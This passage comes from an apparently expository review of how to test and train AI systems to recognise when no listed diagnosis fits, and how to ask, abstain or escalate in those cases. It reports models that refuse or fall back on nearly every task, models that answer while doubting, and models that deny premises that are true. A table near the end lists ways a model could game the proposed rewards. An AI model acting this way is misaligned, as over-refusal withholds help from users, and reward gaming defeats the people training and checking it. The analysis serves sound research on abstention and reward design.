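When evidence arrives gradually, a test can also measure *delay*, the number of observations between the first decisive anomaly and the switch to a wider search. In the daily blood test example, the evidence against A, B and C passed the threshold on day 7, so a system that switched on day 9 would have a delay of two days. The decisive point has to be set independently of the system being tested, for example by an exact calculation in a simulated problem or by a panel of experts in a real case. Cases in which a system never switches have to be counted separately, because otherwise a system that switched promptly in two cases and missed eight would have an excellent average delay.

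### Wrong confidence or a wrong decision rule

A system that answers when no listed explanation fits may be too sure of its answer, or it may know that the answer is doubtful and give it anyway. Hu and colleagues, who found that developers rarely report calibration, offer a framework that separates these failures. The first is *semantic miscalibration*, in which confidence in a claim does not match how often such claims are right. The second is *metacognitive miscalibration*, in which a system misjudges its own competence or the value of answering compared with asking, abstaining or escalating. The framework also includes *distributional miscalibration*, in which a system produces too narrow a range of valid answers, for example by always favouring common diseases, and *probabilistic miscalibration*, in which its outputs do not follow the distribution the user specified, as when a model asked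 for random numbers keeps choosing 7.

With the numbers used above, a system should hand over the invented patient if the chance that A is wrong exceeds 15 percent. A system that puts this chance at 11 percent and answers is applying the rule correctly, but its estimate is too low. A system that puts the chance at 61 percent and still answers has a reasonable estimate but fails to act on it. A test that records only the answers would score the two systems equally, even though the first needs better estimates and the second needs to use the estimates it already has.

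A test can record a confidence rating with each decision to help show whether a system failed to notice that nothing fit, or noticed and chose an answer anyway. Handler and colleagues included such a rating in their answer format. Several results suggest that the decision rule, which determines how a system acts on its doubts, is at least part of the problem. Models in AbstentionBench expressed doubts but answered anyway, and Li and colleagues' models changed their predictions without changing their actions. In Kim and Jung's test, one sentence about missing answers prevented many errors without teaching the models any mathematics.

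This evidence is suggestive at best, because a low confidence rating might reflect the question format more than real doubt. Hu and colleagues also present their categories as a way to diagnose failures and don't claim that they are separate causes. The same error can belong to more than one category.

### A fuller test

Existing tests each cover part of the problem. OncoRounds tests how models gather information, AgentAbstain tests whether agents stop, and HypoArena tests the hypotheses they propose. A fuller test would follow one case from the first odd finding to the end and include versions where a wider search is the wrong response.

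Suppose every version starts with the same record, in which a patient seems to have A but has one abnormal blood result that A does not explain.

| Hidden cause | What investigation would reveal | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A repeat test is normal. | Repeat the test, then diagnose A. |
| Exception | Old records show the same result when the patient was well. | Note the peculiarity, then diagnose A. |
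| Missing fact | The patient recently travelled to a region where B is common, and a test for B is positive. | Ask about travel, then diagnose B. |
| Unlisted cause | The abnormal result recurs, and further findings count against A, B and C. | Propose and test D, or escalate. |

*MedEinst* (2026) already uses pairs of cases with similar symptoms and different diagnoses. Matching all four versions makes the test stricter, because a system that treats every surprise as a new disease would fail three of them. The versions start out identical, so the score depends on what the system does as results come in.

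The test should also vary the penalties while keeping the evidence fixed. Suppose the chance that A is wrong is 61 percent and the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 20. The system should hand over the case if the penalty for doing so is 3, but answer if it is 15. A system with a fixed threshold would get one of the two wrong.

Four separate scores would show where a system fails. The detection score measures how much more often the system reports a misfit once the results rule out A, B and C than in the other versions, and how long it takes to report it. The asking score counts the questions or tests the system needs to obtain the fact that separates the versions. This requires a simulated patient who can answer open questions, including ones the designers did not anticipate.

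The system passes the proposing part if D appears among its first few hypotheses before any result names it. A system that never noticed the misfit would fail this part automatically, so the testers should repeat it after telling the system that A, B and C are wrong. If the system then proposes D, it originally failed because it didn't notice the misfit. If it still doesn't propose D, noticing the misfit would not have led it to the diagnosis.

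Testing escalation requires some cases in which no available test can identify D. One measure is whether the system hands these cases over and keeps the ones it can solve. Another is whether specialists reach the diagnosis faster with the system's handover note than with the patient's record alone. A system can say that nothing fits without asking for help. *CLEAR* compared "None of the Above" with "I don't know" and "I need assistance", and found that reasoning did not consistently lead systems to choose "I need assistance" more often than chance.

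Clinicians would have to check every unlisted case to confirm that A, B and C do not fit. The cases should be new, so that models cannot have seen them in training, and physicians should take the same test under the same conditions. Part of the test should contain unlisted diseases only as often as a clinic would see them, to give a realistic measure of false alarms. With 250 starting cases, four hidden causes and two levels of cost, each system would face 2,000 cases, and a rate near 50 percent in any one group would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

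## Prompting and training the behaviour

Developers can use different instructions or further training to change how a system responds when no listed explanation fits. Many language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good results. If only correct answers are rewarded, a model receives no reward for reporting that none of the listed explanations fits.

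### When a guess pays

Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above 0. If the right answer is missing from the options, both responses earn 0, so training does not discourage guessing.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, add a third outcome called a *fallback*. The model might admit that it is stuck, undo its changes or hand the task to another model. A fallback earns c, a number between 0 and 1. The average rewards are then

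- attempting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- falling back: c

so the model should attempt an answer only if p is greater than c. With c at 0.4, it should attempt a problem that it has a 60 percent chance of solving and fall back on one where the chance is 30 percent. This is Chow's rule in different units. With the earlier costs of 3 for handing over and 20 for an error, c would be 1 − 3/20, or 0.85.

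For the invented patient, A had a probability of 89 percent on the closed list and 39 percent once the list included "something else". At c = 0.4, the model would answer at 89 percent and narrowly fall back at 39 percent. Because the reward depends on how often A turns out to be right, training can correct an inflated 89 percent, but only if the training cases include patients whose disease is not on the list.

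### Asking for it in a prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to do. *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes BODHI, a framework from an MIT-led team that does this for medical AI in two passes. In the first pass, the model estimates its uncertainty, identifies missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any danger signs. In the second, it writes its reply to the clinician. It proceeds if it is confident and the case is simple, and recommends a human expert if its confidence is low and the case is complex.

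*Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the concept, sorts cases by complexity and stakes instead. It calls for questions when a case is unusual, human review when it is dangerous, and escalation when it is both. In its fictional example, a program warns a doctor that it learned mostly from younger patients and may be unreliable for a 78-year-old.

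The team tested the prompts on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, a difficult version of the medical benchmark described earlier.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that ask for missing context | 7.8% → 97.3% | 0% → 73.5% |
| Overall score | 2.5% → 19.1% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Communication quality | Down about 12 points | Down about 12 points |

The jump in questions is unsurprising, because the prompt tells the model to write some. *BODHI Framework*, the team's website, calls the results preliminary and says that models should nearly always ask for context in the test cases. The test therefore cannot show whether BODHI also asks needless questions when a case is clear. The researchers think the benchmark penalises cautious replies for sounding less polished. That may be true, but a busy clinician could also find such replies less useful. According to *How to create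 “humble” AI* from MIT News, the team is now adding the framework to systems based on a hospital database and introducing it to clinicians.

Other prompts have had smaller effects. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that telling agents to explore their environment before acting raised their success rate by an average of 2.6 points across three benchmarks. The safety prompt tested by Handler and colleagues helped every model but left many errors. *CLEAR* found in preliminary tests that changing the instructions did not alter its main results, and concluded that better prompts would not easily fix the models' reluctance to admit uncertainty.

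### Why a reward for stopping can backfire

Arora and colleagues found that giving a model a reward of c for falling back, which is meant to teach it to stop at the right time, often teaches it to stop every time. The usual training methods, called *policy gradients*, have the model try each problem several times and then make the tries with above-average rewards more likely. A model that starts out solving 20 percent of its problems gets an average reward of 0.2 per attempt. If c is 0.4, falling back gets twice that reward, so training makes fallbacks more common.

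At its current level of ability, the model does better by falling back, but it then loses the practice that would have improved that ability. When it falls back almost every time, nearly all its tries earn the same reward, so training has little to reinforce. Arora and colleagues proved that the update shrinks in proportion to the probability of the other outcomes.

They demonstrated this with a small neural network that navigated mazes. It could always reach the goal in principle, but a safe square was much easier to reach. With c at 0.3 or above, the network soon went to the safe square every time. At 0.2, it sometimes reached the goal but soon stopped improving. At 0.1, it stopped using the safe square.

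Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error)).

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so the pressure to succeed does not disappear. Suppose 32 tries at a problem produce 1 success, 27 fallbacks and 4 errors, and c is 0.4. The ordinary reward for the success is 2.5 times the reward for a fallback. GracefulRL gives the success 43 times the weight of a fallback, before an adjustment that reduces extreme weights.

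This formula does not follow the break-even rule exactly. If every attempt at a problem has a 20 percent chance of success and c is 0.4, the rule is never to attempt it, but the formula is highest when the model attempts it 75 percent of the time. This keeps the model practising but allows more errors. However, if every attempt at a problem fails, the success term drops out of the update, and training pushes the model towards falling back.

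Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with five values of a parameter c. The instructions paired with these values ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) reduced errors from 79.1 to 8.9 percent. It also lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points, a loss of about one in seven correct answers. Most of the answers the model withheld would have been wrong, since it could solve at most 21 percent of these problems even when it always tried.

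In the game Minesweeper, a reward for stopping safely also helped the model win more often. The model had twelve turns to uncover every safe square, and uncovering a mine ended the game. Running out of turns without hitting a mine counted as a fallback. With the fallback reward c set to 0.5, the model won 77.4 percent of games and hit a mine in 6.0 percent, compared with 67.4 and 17.0 percent when only winning earned a reward. Without the fallback reward, the model hit more mines late in the game, when only a risky move could still earn a reward.

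The mathematics training also made the model better at abstaining on AbstentionBench, which covers many other subjects. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks, and they acknowledge that a suitable fallback can be hard to define.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead train a model to state its confidence accurately, then withhold answers below a threshold. One such method, RLCR, uses the reward

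y − (y − q)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer given with 90 percent confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one loses 0.81 at 90 percent confidence but only 0.01 at 10 percent. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, so exaggerating confidence does not pay. With a threshold of 0.4, the system shows only answers whose confidence is at least 40 percent, and a hospital could raise the threshold without retraining the model.

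In a comparison by Arora and colleagues, GracefulRL produced more correct answers and fewer errors than RLCR at both model sizes tested. The larger RLCR model's accuracy on AIME peaked early and then fell, while its calibration kept improving. The smaller one learned to use only the confidence values 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on the training problems. GracefulRL's developers ran this comparison, and better-tuned calibration training might do better.

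RLCR rewards the same stated confidence, and GracefulRL rewards the same fallback, whether the model is undecided between diseases A and B or no listed disease fits.

### Stopping when something is missing

Long reasoning can obscure a correct early judgement. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with 83 people. The people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable ones, although they usually needed no more than the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing.

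The researchers therefore combined a reward for the right outcome with a penalty for continuing to reason after the model had determined whether information was missing. About 60 percent of the training questions were unanswerable. In four small models, abstention improved by 14.7 percent on average and reasoning became 44 percent shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer.

This makes sense for an arithmetic problem with a number deleted, because more thinking can't recover the number. In diagnosis, though, discovering that information is missing should often start an investigation. A penalty for continuing could teach a model to stop at the first plausible gap, which would be another form of premature closure.

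Some interventions use a model's own signs that a question is unanswerable, without retraining the model. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interrupted models that were failing to abstain on flawed mathematics problems. When asked, the models could often explain why the problem had no answer. By the end of the reasoning, probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80 percent accuracy in most models.

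Liu and colleagues then used a probe to monitor the model's reasoning and encouraged the model to abstain when the probe detected an unanswerable problem. Across five models, correct abstention rose from 17–54 percent to 61–78 percent. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points and rose slightly in one model. The probe had learned from thousands of similar flawed problems, so these results do not show that a probe could recognise when a disease is missing from a differential diagnosis.

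### More refusals or better judgement

A model can abstain more often without getting better at recognising what it does not know. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search an old copy of the game's wiki, but 300 of the questions were about features the wiki documented only after that copy was made.

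Three of the models had received extra training to abstain. Trust-Align 3B, one of the three, said it lacked the answer to 89.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 percent for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones. All three were on or near the best trade-off ordinary models had already achieved between admitting ignorance and attempting answers. The training had made them more cautious, but no better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The AIME result looks much better, partly because the model tested there had few correct answers to lose.

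Thakur and colleagues also count *premise denial* separately from abstention. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, one model replied that no such item existed. The armour did exist, but it was missing from the model's sources because it was new. A diagnostic system makes the same mistake if it dismisses a patient's illness because no known disease matches. A reward that counts every refusal as abstention would encourage this mistake.

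The models admitted ignorance on fewer unanswerable questions when they could search more. The average fell from 56.4 percent with one search to 46.4 percent when they could request up to two more, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than a percentage point. In one example, GPT-OSS 120B first admitted that it knew nothing about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and based its answer on that. Rewarding a system simply for investigating more could therefore produce more wrong answers of this kind.

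### Training a model to ask

Several methods reward a model for the questions it asks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a score called Ask-F1, which combines the share of questions that were useful with the share of missing facts that the questions obtained. If a model asks four questions, two of them useful, and obtains two of three missing facts, the shares are 0.50 and 0.67 and the score is 0.57. In training, the model earns a reward for each useful question and a penalty for each irrelevant one, and a further condition prevents it from doing well by never asking. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking for help with software tasks, and vice versa.

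Rewarding questions directly may work better than rewarding only the final result. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) trained a model to clarify vague requests for data. A question-based reward raised the share of missing details the model obtained from 68.4 to 77.4 percent and its success rate from 50.4 to 54.6 percent. Models rewarded for the final result scored lower on both measures. However, each method had only one training run and the amount of training differed between methods, so the comparison is weak evidence that the type of reward caused the difference in scores.

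A bonus for asking questions can also fail to improve success. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents to handle users who leave things out, and added a bonus for questions that repaired a misunderstanding. The bonus changed the reward in only 2 to 7 percent of groups of attempts, and success did not improve. The agents already asked many questions, but could not identify which task requirement was still open.

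*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on examples of clinical inquiry. On HealthBench Hard, its score for seeking context rose from 22.9 to 47.3, and its accuracy score from 34.9 to 44.0. Other parts of its training may have contributed, but seeking more context apparently doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

All these methods teach a model to obtain facts that somebody has already identified as missing. Asking the invented patient about travel helps only if the model can then propose D. Research on revising hypotheses has mostly used artificial problems, such as the game that Li and colleagues trained small transformers to play and the simulated systems in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*.

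### A recipe for missing causes

A training programme could combine these ideas. The studies above support some of its parts, but not the whole.

1. Take cases with a known cause and remove that cause from the list the model receives.
2. Match each one with an ordinary case that starts with the same record, but where a listed diagnosis is right and the odd finding is noise or a harmless exception.
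3. Let the model ask questions, order tests, propose diagnoses outside the list and escalate.
4. Pay 1 for the right final diagnosis, whether or not it was listed, 0.4 for escalating and 0 for a wrong diagnosis. Charge 0.02 for each question or test.

The table shows the average reward for five ways of behaving if A is right in half of the cases and the unlisted D is right in the other half. Three questions are enough to tell A and D apart.

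| Behaviour | A is right | D is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Always escalates | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Asks three questions, then answers A or escalates | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Asks three questions, then answers A, or finds D half the time and otherwise escalates | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Does the same after twenty questions | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

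The model gets a higher reward for stopping at the right time than for guessing, and the highest reward for finding D. These rewards would probably need something like GracefulRL's objective to keep the model from learning to escalate every time, though its formula covers only three outcomes and would have to account for a penalty for asking questions.

A model trained on equal numbers of cases with listed and unlisted causes will assign far too much probability to unlisted causes in a clinic where they affect 2 percent of patients. If it gives "something else" a probability of 56 percent after training, correcting for the clinic's rate reduces this to about 2.5 percent. Developers could vary the share of cases with unlisted causes during training and include that share in the model's input. They should not leave these cases out, because Li and colleagues found that transformers assigned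 almost no probability to a kind of rule that was missing from their training.

At first the model may never find D, so no reward would reinforce the right investigation. Early training cases could state that A, B and C are wrong, and later ones could leave this out. The reward could also credit individual questions. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) credits each question with the evidence that it led the agent to retrieve. The true cause is known in training, so a separate model could estimate the probability of D before and after each answer, and the reward for the question would be the difference. If the probability rises from 1 to 10 percent and then to 60, the rewards for the two questions are 0.09 and 0.50. Splitting them into ten smaller questions would take longer without increasing the total reward of 0.59.

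A model could exploit every part of this design.

| Part | How a model could game it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Removed causes | Spot traces of the editing, such as a shorter list | Give both versions lists of the same length and style |
| Matched ordinary cases | Memorise which odd findings are harmless | Use the same finding as noise in some cases and a real clue in others |
| Reward for escalating | Escalate everything difficult, with a standard note | Pay in full only if the note correctly identifies the unexplained findings |
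| Price on questions | Pack ten questions into one, or skip a necessary test | Charge for each fact requested, and make errors cost more than tests |
| Credit for questions | Persuade the separate model that D is likely | Show that model only the facts, never the first model's reasoning |
| Reward for new diagnoses | Name fifty rare diseases so that one is right | Accept one final diagnosis, and require a prediction before each test |

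To avoid visible signs of editing, Thakur and colleagues chose the question-writing model whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording, and dropped questions with clues such as "new" or "recently". *Asking What Matters* (2026) discourages stock questions with a reward that screens out sets of questions that the original request already answers or that resemble those asked about other tasks. The reward then scores whether the user could answer the questions and whether the answers would matter. In diagnosis, however, a strict filter against generic questions could remove useful ones, because "What else changed before you became ill?" suits almost any patient and may be the question that reveals D.

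The simulated patient is another weak point. If it answers "Do I have the right diagnosis yet?", the model can find D by guessing repeatedly, so the simulated patient should give only information that a real patient or test could provide. The final check should use kinds of cause that were absent from training. For instance, a model trained on hidden infections could be tested on a hidden poisoning or a faulty laboratory machine. If it finds only infections, it has learned to look for the kind of cause that was hidden in training.
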